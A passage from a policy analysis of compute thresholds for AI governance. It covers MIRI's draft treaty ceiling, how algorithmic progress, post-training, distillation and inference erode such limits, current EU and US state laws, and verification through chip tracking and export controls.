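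START I's negotiations were also slow, taking nine years with interruptions, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A compute limit proposed at the start of talks that long and never revised would loosen almost 20,000-fold by their end at *g* = 3.

The number of warheads per missile grew much more slowly than effective compute would under a fixed threshold. The average American missile carried one warhead in 1969 and 4.2 in 1979, an increase of about 15 per cent a year. Effective compute would rise fourfold in 15 months at *g* = 3 and in nine months at *g* = 6. The comparison exaggerates the difference in one respect, because effective compute is only an input to capability. It is also too favourable to AI limits, because the number of warheads on a missile had to level off and no comparable limit on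 training efficiency is known.

### A draft agreement with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for a ban based on training compute. All four authors work at MIRI. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and think that building it with anything like current methods could cause human extinction. Their draft would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, to keep the restrictions in place until researchers had learned to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

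The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. For a training run in the middle band, a developer would have to submit its training code and data and could use only methods on an approved list. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and the coalition's technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

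The ceiling is deliberately below what the leading developers already use. The draft compares it with the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴) and gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10²⁴), which were close to the best models of 2025. It cites as precedents the Washington Naval Treaty and START I, whose limits required the parties to give up weapons they had.

In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI says it would rather limit capabilities directly. But a developer can measure capabilities only after training, when it may be too late, while compute can be estimated beforehand. MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect one to two years after the paper was written. By then, 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a more capable model, so MIRI set the ceiling on training compute lower than it otherwise might have.

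The draft describes the gap as "a buffer against algorithmic progress" but doesn't say how large it is. Measured against the three models above, it is a factor of three to five. At *g* = 3, developers would use up a threefold gap in one year and a fivefold gap in about 18 months. At *g* = 6, either gap would last less than a year. On the draft's timetable, a developer could therefore probably train the equivalent of DeepSeek-V3 legally by the time the ban began. The ban could still work, because the draft does not treat those models as dangerous and the margin that matters is between the ceiling and the first dangerous model.

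After entry into force, the draft relies on a ban on research into better methods to hold *g* down, and on a power to revise the thresholds. According to the paper, without the research ban, the size of the chip clusters that inspectors have to watch would shrink by a factor of three each year. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Such a cluster would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, long enough to make a secret run impractical. After two years of progress at *g* = 3, it could achieve the same result in 81 days.

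The paper also raises the problem of sudden jumps, which an average rate conceals. It cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once. By the 77-fold estimate of Gundlach and colleagues, it was worth about four years' progress. If the compute needed fell steadily, the parties would at least have time to see that the threshold was losing its effect.

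### The difficulty of choosing a number

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model, as MIRI says in its draft agreement. Developers can use formulas called *scaling laws* to predict from small training runs how well a larger model will predict text. But how well a model predicts text is not a reliable guide to what it can do, and the formulas hold only while methods and data stay the same. MIRI calls its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with less compute using the methods known when the agreement begins.

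Suppose that with 2025 methods the danger starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, so that the ban begins with a hundredfold margin. The margin would last about 50 months at *g* = 3, 31 months at *g* = 6 and two years at *g* = 10. A delay as long as START I's would leave some margin at *g* = 3 but none at the two faster rates. If the danger starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, these times halve. A tenfold error in the danger level, which nobody can currently rule out, therefore matters about as much as the choice between *g* = 3 and *g* = 10.

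The paper concludes from this uncertainty that the ceiling should be low, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff. The argument is reasonable if one accepts that the danger exists. For a government that doubts it, the same uncertainty is a reason to hesitate before giving up useful technology. The formulas cannot settle that disagreement.

A low limit also restricts ordinary work. Training at 10²⁴ FLOP costs around $1 million, which many companies can afford, and developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025. At the same price per operation, a run at the lower limit of 10²² FLOP costs around $10,000. A developer that slightly exceeded that limit would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

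MIRI responds that hobbyists would not cross the lower limit by accident, since reaching it takes about a week on 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and people could keep using models trained before the agreement, including those above the ceiling. These terms would protect most users of AI from the restrictions, but would give less protection to a university laboratory or a small company that wanted to train a new general-purpose model.

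The burden would grow if research continued and the parties tried to keep the ban equally strict. At *g* = 3, they would have to lower the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and at *g* = 6 in about two and a half. This would ban every training run in the middle band, which the draft allows with approval. Verification would also become harder, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ on 1,000. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) describes the end point of this trend, where a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and limits on compute probably become unworkable.

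## Gains in capability that training-compute rules miss

Besides improving their training methods, developers can increase capability under a fixed compute threshold by using computation outside the main training run. A threshold may leave this computation out or give it far too little weight for its effect on capability. In 2025 OpenAI released a model that was better than its predecessor at many tasks and had probably taken less compute to train.

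### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

One kind of post-training is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems, such as programming exercises, and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more compute productively in post-training. The result was *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute.

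Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. Its example supposes that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would have matched its performance. The factor of ten is rough, because it is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

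GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet did better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and did not have enough time, training problems or spare compute to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

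Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts with one per cent of the compute used for pre-training would match it in eight months, and further growth would then become very expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

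A rule can add post-training operations to a model's total, but this closes only part of the gap. In the example, post-training is 1 per cent of the first budget and 9 per cent of the second, yet it replaces $180 million of pre-training. A rule that counts all operations alike would give the cheaper model about a ninth of the other's total, although the two perform equally well. To treat them equally, regulators would have to either weight post-training by its effect, which nobody can measure reliably, or lower the threshold for every model.

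Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, suggest lowering the training-compute threshold to create a safety buffer. They cite estimates that current post-training enhancements improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. A threshold that covers every model that could match an unenhanced model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore have to be between about 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

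Training-compute rules also leave out the compute used for experiments. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Its spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final training run was smaller. A rule could count all the compute a developer uses for research in a year, but one could infer little about any particular model from that total.

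### Longer reasoning at inference

A model uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token it produces. If it has 100 billion parameters, an answer of 500 tokens takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, and one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes 10¹⁶. The longer answer is often better, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Producing 600 million of the longer answers would take as much compute as the training did.

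Pistillo and colleagues point out that developers can therefore build an equally capable system with less training compute by using more compute at inference. Users can get some of the same benefit by asking a question several times and choosing the best answer. A model's capability then depends partly on how much compute its user can afford.

Regulators could consider both a model's training compute and the compute it uses to answer a standard set of questions. Pistillo and colleagues raise this option but doubt it is practical, because developers rarely publish figures for inference compute and researchers know less about how it affects capability than they do about training compute.

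The alternative is to limit or monitor the chips that run models. An agreement would then have to cover far more places because, as Barnett notes, a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. He adds that if a model became dangerous only with very large amounts of inference, the computing power needed might exist only in large clusters that an agreement already monitored.

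Counting chips would still miss improvements in how efficiently they run models. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

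### Training on data from other models

Developers increasingly train models on *synthetic data*, text that other models have written. Suppose a developer has a model with a trillion parameters write a trillion tokens of exercises and solutions, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then trains a new model with 10 billion parameters on the result, which takes only 6 × 10²² FLOP. If the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the new model's total could range from 6 × 10²² to just over 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on what the rule includes.

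| What the rule includes | Total for the new model, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Its own training | 6 × 10²² |
| Also writing the data | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Also training the model that wrote the data | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI asks whether to count the larger model's training but does not answer. Counting it would add 10²⁶ FLOP to the total for every model that learned from the large one, even a weak model that learned from only a few pages of its output. Leaving out data generation would ignore 97 per cent of the compute the developer used on the new model. Counting data generation but not the larger model's training is a reasonable compromise, but it works only when the developer knows where the data came from. Web text now includes much machine writing of unknown origin.

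### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a new model to reproduce what a stronger one can do. The compute used to train the new model is a particularly poor guide to its capability, because much of what it learns depends on the stronger model's earlier training. A rule would have to require developers to record which model learned from which, and apply some of the stronger model's obligations to the models distilled from it.

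New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version it passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, as well as any model distilled from one of these if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The $5 million threshold protects small developers, but it also exempts any distillation that costs less.

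Capabilities spread quickly from the leading models. According to Epoch AI, in October 2026 the best model whose parameters anyone could download was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. Distillation cannot explain all of this spread, because the developers of open models also do their own research. The delay still roughly indicates how long a rule that covers only the largest training runs can limit a capability to a few developers.

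### Training across several sites

Spreading a training run over several data centres does not change the number of operations it takes. A compute threshold for each model still covers the run, provided that someone adds up the operations at every site. Distributed training is a problem for rules that count data centres or limit the size of each one.

Training a model on more than one cluster is already ordinary commercial engineering. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company did this for that model because no single cluster had enough compute.

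A rule would have to count the chips available for a training run wherever they are. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips more than buildings. They think an agreement may also have to monitor fairly small sites, because several sites with 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, and reducing their permitted size if that is not enough. Reducing the permitted size would give inspectors more sites to visit.

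### What existing laws count

Four measures show how far lawmakers have dealt with these gaps. All impose duties on developers, such as reporting or safety planning, and none bans training. The table describes New York's act as the legislature passed it. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

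| Measure | Threshold in operations | Later training | Who may revise the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Included up to deployment | European Commission |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Not specified | Secretary of Commerce |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning included | Legislature, on yearly advice from a state department |
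| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶, with a cost above $100 million | Not specified, but some distilled models included | Legislature |

The EU's definition is the broadest. Its threshold applies to cumulative compute, and the act's preamble lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) among the activities that count, as Pistillo and colleagues report. The EU total for the small model in the example would therefore be about 2.1 × 10²⁴. But the definition covers only work before deployment, so it excludes the compute used for longer reasoning once people are using the model.

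California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act counts the computing power a developer uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an existing model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning alone, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. According to Epoch AI, discussions in 2025 suggested that European regulators would treat a fine-tuned version as a separate model only if it significantly changed the original's level of risk.

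The EU presumes that a model above its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold, or once they know that it will, and lets them contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, so the EU can still deal with a capable model that falls below the threshold.

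Governments have given officials the power to update compute thresholds, but updating them has proved harder. The 2023 order still had its 10²⁶ threshold when President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Commission can adjust the EU threshold through a *delegated act*, without a new law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on their companies. According to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026 but gave low priority to work on other criteria for systemic risk. In April it had still not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).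 California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027.

The European debate also shows that a fixed threshold can become outdated in two opposite ways. It covers more companies as developers train more models with large amounts of compute, so governments want to raise it. But when developers get more capability from each operation, or from operations the rule doesn't count, capable models increasingly fall below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it.

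### How many models exceed the thresholds

An Epoch AI list that runs to mid-2025 contains 33 models with an estimated training compute of at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It also includes 22 models that were probably below that level but might have exceeded it. Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶), have estimates above 10²⁶. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and its range extends down to 5 × 10²⁵.

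The number of models above the compute thresholds has been rising. Pistillo and colleagues, whose data are mostly from 2024, knew of no model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to cross the EU threshold in the following months.

Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI often estimates it by comparing a model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. In tests on known cases, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because extra compute at inference raises their scores. Outsiders therefore have the most trouble estimating training compute for these models, even though their capability depends least on it.

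Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute fall on both sides of California's threshold. The list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below it. But if pre-training cost about $200 million, as in Epoch AI's later example, and 10²⁴ FLOP costs around $1 million, the model would have used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above it. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, so it is more likely to be below the threshold, even though it was more capable at many tasks.

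### Whether compute measures risk

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued against relying on compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites her argument that scaling laws are patterns observed in past models and are not guaranteed to continue. Such critics want thresholds to combine several measures.

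Later evidence supports her. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than three times its training compute, while the compute of the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. The largest models were often not the best. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

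Compute is also a weak measure of what specialised models can do. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute to train by the standards of large language models. When researchers turned MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model, towards toxicity, it proposed tens of thousands of harmful molecules in under six hours. Pistillo and colleagues give both examples but still defend compute thresholds. The 2023 order partly addressed this problem with a lower threshold for biological models.

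The main reply is that a threshold only has to select which models to examine. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler describe training compute as an "initial filter", according to Scholefield and colleagues. In the article he wrote with Pistillo and two other researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, Heim also calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". On average, models trained with more compute are more capable and can do more harm. Developers can estimate the compute before training starts, and only well-funded ones can afford large amounts. A threshold therefore exempts small companies and universities at little added risk, and regulators can concentrate on testing the models above it.

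The other measures have problems too. Heim and Koessler note that training data quality has no standard measure and that model design is hard to quantify. Pistillo and colleagues consider writing thresholds in effective compute, such as 10²⁵ FLOP at 2023 efficiency, but find no agreed way to calculate it. They want regulators to have the power to update a threshold quickly, and Heim and Koessler suggest revising it as often as every couple of months, a pace no government has come close to.

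The reply is convincing for a reporting rule. GPT-5 may have used less compute than GPT-4.5, but it was very probably above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU filter would still select it. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold has to notify the Commission but can argue for an exemption, and the Commission can still designate a dangerous model that stays below it.

However, the filter is only as useful as the tests that follow it. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Small changes in how testers word a question can also alter the results considerably.

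### A filter compared with a treaty ceiling

Training compute has to be a much more accurate indicator of danger when a treaty bans training above a certain number of operations than when it is used as a filter. A filter is useful only if most dangerous models are above the threshold, but a ban is safe only if no dangerous model can be trained below it, because training there is legal. The ban also applies to every model above the threshold, since a developer cannot show that a larger model would have been harmless.

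MIRI bases its ceiling on compute because compute, unlike capability, can be estimated before training. That is a good reason to use it, but does not make it a more accurate measure of danger. Reinforcement learning, distillation and longer inference could all make models more capable without exceeding the ceiling. Missing a dangerous model is worse under a ceiling than under a reporting rule, where regulators may examine the model late, because the treaty would have failed at its main purpose.

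Proposals for international agreements also set widely different compute thresholds. The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, although they trigger oversight in some proposals and a ban in others. A reader of MIRI's post thought superintelligence might be possible with only 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100 chip, and argued that no plan should depend on a limit too low to enforce. Another reader suspected that lawmakers had based the existing thresholds on political feasibility rather than safety analysis, and MIRI agreed.

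The filter argument does apply to a treaty that uses compute to decide which models to inspect. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty in which a compute threshold triggers audits, and a network of national safety institutes can stop development if the risk is unacceptable. MIRI's draft bans training above a compute threshold and monitors training in a band below it.

Inspectors in such a system could adapt a rule from SALT II, which counted every missile of a type as MIRVed if its owner had ever tested that type with MIRVs. They could classify a model by its best result in tests that include further training and ample computing power for inference, even if its developer planned to sell a more limited version. This would account for improvements that a count of training operations misses, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors test their most advanced models, which is more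 intrusive than letting them count operations.

If those tests found a catastrophically dangerous model, a limit on further training would no longer be enough. As Barnett explains, governments would then have to monitor inference, either by detecting prohibited uses or by checking that chips run only approved models. They would have to monitor even small clusters that could run the model.

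## Limits based on chips and chip factories

Inspectors can count chips without knowing anything about the models that run on them. Only a few factories can make AI chips, whereas a trained model is a file that its owner can copy, and a short paper may be enough to describe a better training method. Several proposals for AI agreements therefore rely on counting hardware, usually to enforce a limit on training compute.

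Hardware also seems to change more slowly than software. Barnett calls chip manufacturing one of the most complex industrial processes ever developed and notes that new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. If a hardware limit weakened only as fast as countries could build new factories, the parties would have years to adjust it. American export controls have relied on hardware limits for more than thirty years, so they offer a test of this idea.

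### The supply chain

AI chips are made on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. A chip factory, or fab, builds up the circuits in layers, using lithography machines that project patterns onto the wafer with light. The finished wafer is then cut into processors. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors in late 2025. Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips, and most AI chips were made using versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants could run.

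The processor also needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it in use. Two or three companies dominate HBM production. Packaging plants mount the processor and the memory stacks on a common base, and other companies build the finished chips into servers for data centres. In 2026 Barnett still considered the supply chain extremely concentrated, and noted that relatively few large data centres held the vast majority of the world's AI computing power.

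An agreement could count something at each step.

| Step | Possible counted unit | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | EUV machines in use | How many wafers each machine processes, and for which products |
| Fabrication | Wafers or processors | The speed of each processor |
| High-bandwidth memory | Memory stacks | AI chips that use other memory |
| Packaging and testing | Finished chips, by serial number | Where the chips go afterwards |
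| Data centres | Installed chips or total computing power | Small or undeclared sites |

Counting lithography machines gives the longest warning, since a country has to obtain them well before it can produce chips in quantity. But the same machines make phone processors, so their number is a poor measure of AI capacity. Finished chips are a better measure, and Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily tell current AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and specialised circuits. However, there are far more chips than machines, and chips are easier to move.

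Inspectors could compare counts from different steps of production. If each AI chip needs six memory stacks and the memory companies deliver six million, about a million chips should leave the packaging plants. A large shortfall would suggest that some chips had gone elsewhere.

China is an exception to this concentration because it has a growing supply chain of its own, which already produces some notable AI chips. Taiwan's disputed status would also complicate a treaty that depended on inspecting TSMC. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan accepts these under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although it is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

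### Declared chips and monitored data centres

MIRI's draft agreement regulates chips mainly to enforce its ban on large training runs. It would require the parties to declare nearly all their chips but would not cap how many they may own.

The draft measures computing power in *H100-equivalents*. One unit is the speed of an Nvidia H100 chip, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A chip four times as fast counts as four units, much as START I counted each missile as carrying the number of warheads attributed to its type. Any set of linked chips with more than 16 units of computing power, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory (the amount in 16 H100s), would have to be in a declared facility.

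Each party would have 120 days from entry into force to find these clusters, consolidate them and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

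Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factory until installation. A factory whose output they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Parties could normally sell chips to one another, but sales of manufacturing equipment would need approval from both the United States and China. Chips become obsolete within a few years, whereas a country that left the agreement could keep using a factory for much longer. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles similarly allowed inspectors to monitor former missile plants for 13 years. They could weigh vehicles leaving the plants and, in some cases, X-ray them.

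Scher and colleagues want to track old chips as well as new ones, although tracking only new chips would be simpler and these will soon outnumber the old. Their reason is that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the world had ten million H100-equivalents and inspectors found 99 per cent of them, 100,000 would be missing. The draft assumes that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training. At that speed, the missing chips could together reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours.

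Chips are harder to find at smaller sites. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Their limit of 16 is well below that, so inspectors would depend on sales records, compulsory reporting and help from local police. These are useful when a company is hiding chips from its government, but much less useful when the government itself is hiding them.

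Chips might eventually report their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a chip answers signals from servers in known places, and the response time shows the maximum distance between the chip and each server. A chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip would identify itself with a secret key, so the system would fail if someone extracted the key.

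Inspectors also need to know what declared chips are doing, and one method is to account for the chips' working time. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its operator can show inspectors what the chips did for 95 per cent of that time, 36,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, enough for about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, a secret run would take nearly eight months to reach the draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a little over two days to reach 10²² FLOP, above which a run needs approval. To rule out an unapproved run of that size within a month, the operator would have to account for 99.6 per cent of the time.

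Inspectors could check an operator's records by repeating some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart admit that building one would be difficult, and consider limits on connections between chips more promising. During large training runs, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas answering a user requires sending only text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The group could still run models but could not take part efficiently in a large training run.

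Most of these techniques need years of development. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip monitoring devices that could resist a government's attempts to defeat them, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Until then, an agreement would need inspectors and cameras on site, and operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not adequately monitor. The IAEA already monitors nuclear facilities on a comparable scale, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Military data centres would be the hardest case. The draft would allow less intrusive checks there, but acknowledges that other parties might consider this unfair.

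### Export controls on computers in the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States required licences to export fast computers to countries such as China and Russia. It measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Between 1993 and January 2002, presidents revised the speed threshold for requiring a licence seven times and raised it nearly a thousandfold, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. On average, the threshold doubled about every ten months. The table shows some of the thresholds for exports to China and Russia.

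| Date | Licence required above, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Better computers were only part of the reason for the increases, so the increases are weaker evidence than they seem that hardware limits age quickly. Manufacturers wanted to sell more machines abroad, and officials accepted their arguments with little checking. To justify the increase of January 2002, the government told Congress that computers capable of about 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available early that year, and named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May only one, Unisys, was making such a computer. Some of the others said there was no software or market for machines that powerful. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) had similarly criticized the 1996 increase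 for relying on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that nobody could control such computers.

The Clinton administration also argued that controls were ineffective because the computers were available in other countries, as The Register (2001) reported. This argument was stronger for ordinary computers than it would be for today's AI chips, which come from far fewer suppliers.

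A more serious problem was that the rule applied to each machine separately. Buyers could link many slower computers, none of which needed a licence, into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had used readily available parts to build clusters with speeds of up to 70,000 MTOPS, while the licence threshold for a single machine was 28,000. The Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

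Officials disagreed about how much this mattered. The State Department believed clusters had made the controls unworkable. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that a cluster was not as capable as a single fast machine, and experts at the Los Alamos laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. These objections were reasonable at the time, but they have little force for AI because developers now routinely train their largest models on thousands of linked chips.

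The computer controls limited the speed of each machine but not the number a country could buy, whereas SALT I limited the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. In both cases, a country could still increase its total capability through the factor left unlimited.

### From chip specifications to total computing power

The United States returned to performance thresholds in October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip fell under the main rule if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. The measure of processing power, *total processing performance* (TPP), is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The limit was 4,800, and the H100's TPP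 is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

Nvidia then legally avoided the rule by designing two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, with slower connections. BIS believed the chips could still offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University.

In October 2023 BIS removed connection speed from the test. It kept the TPP limit of 4,800, as DIGITIMES reported, and added a limit on *performance density*, which is roughly a chip's processing power divided by its area. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing* explains that the new limit was meant to stop customers from buying a larger number of smaller chips instead. Dividing a chip with a TPP of 6,000 into four equal parts reduces the TPP of each to 1,500 but leaves the density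 unchanged. The revision took effect on 16 November, about 13 months after the original rule (BIS 2023).

The A800 and H800 also show a risk in the plan to slow connections between groups of chips. They remained useful for training despite a moderate reduction in connection speed. Scher and Thiergart propose a much larger reduction, which inspectors would check on site, but their plan would still require confirming that new training methods had not made the reduction ineffective.

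The next major change relaxed the policy. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to China if the government received a 25 per cent fee, as JD Supra reported. In January BIS (2026) replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The new TPP limit was more than four times the 2022 one. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", but he also said that the sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

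In November 2026 BIS began to limit total computing power as well. Its earlier rules had not covered chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. Exporters now need a licence if a data centre, or several linked data centres, will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

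A limit on total computing power is much harder to weaken by redesigning chips, because it covers both their number and their speed. It is still generous by the standards of MIRI's draft. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 750 H100s would need about 15 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. In a year they could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵, more than twice the EU's threshold.

The American rules took four years to move from a limit on each chip to one that also covers total computing power. The nuclear treaties took 19 years, from SALT I to START I, to move from limiting launchers to limiting warheads. But BIS could rewrite its rules without China's consent, while amending a treaty would have required it. A treaty based on the specifications of October 2022 might still have exempted the A800 and H800 while the parties argued about an amendment.

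The history of export controls therefore supports only part of the claim that limits on hardware go out of date slowly. The factories and their suppliers have changed slowly, but the performance figures in the rules have needed frequent revision, both because companies designed products around them and because governments changed their minds about what companies could sell.

### Ceilings on chips, computing power and factory output

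A treaty could limit the number of chips a country owns, their total computing power, or the number its factories make each year. Suppose a country has one million H100s, chips last five years, production just replaces those that wear out, and the speed of new chips doubles every two years. The table shows how much computing power the country could have after four years under each limit.

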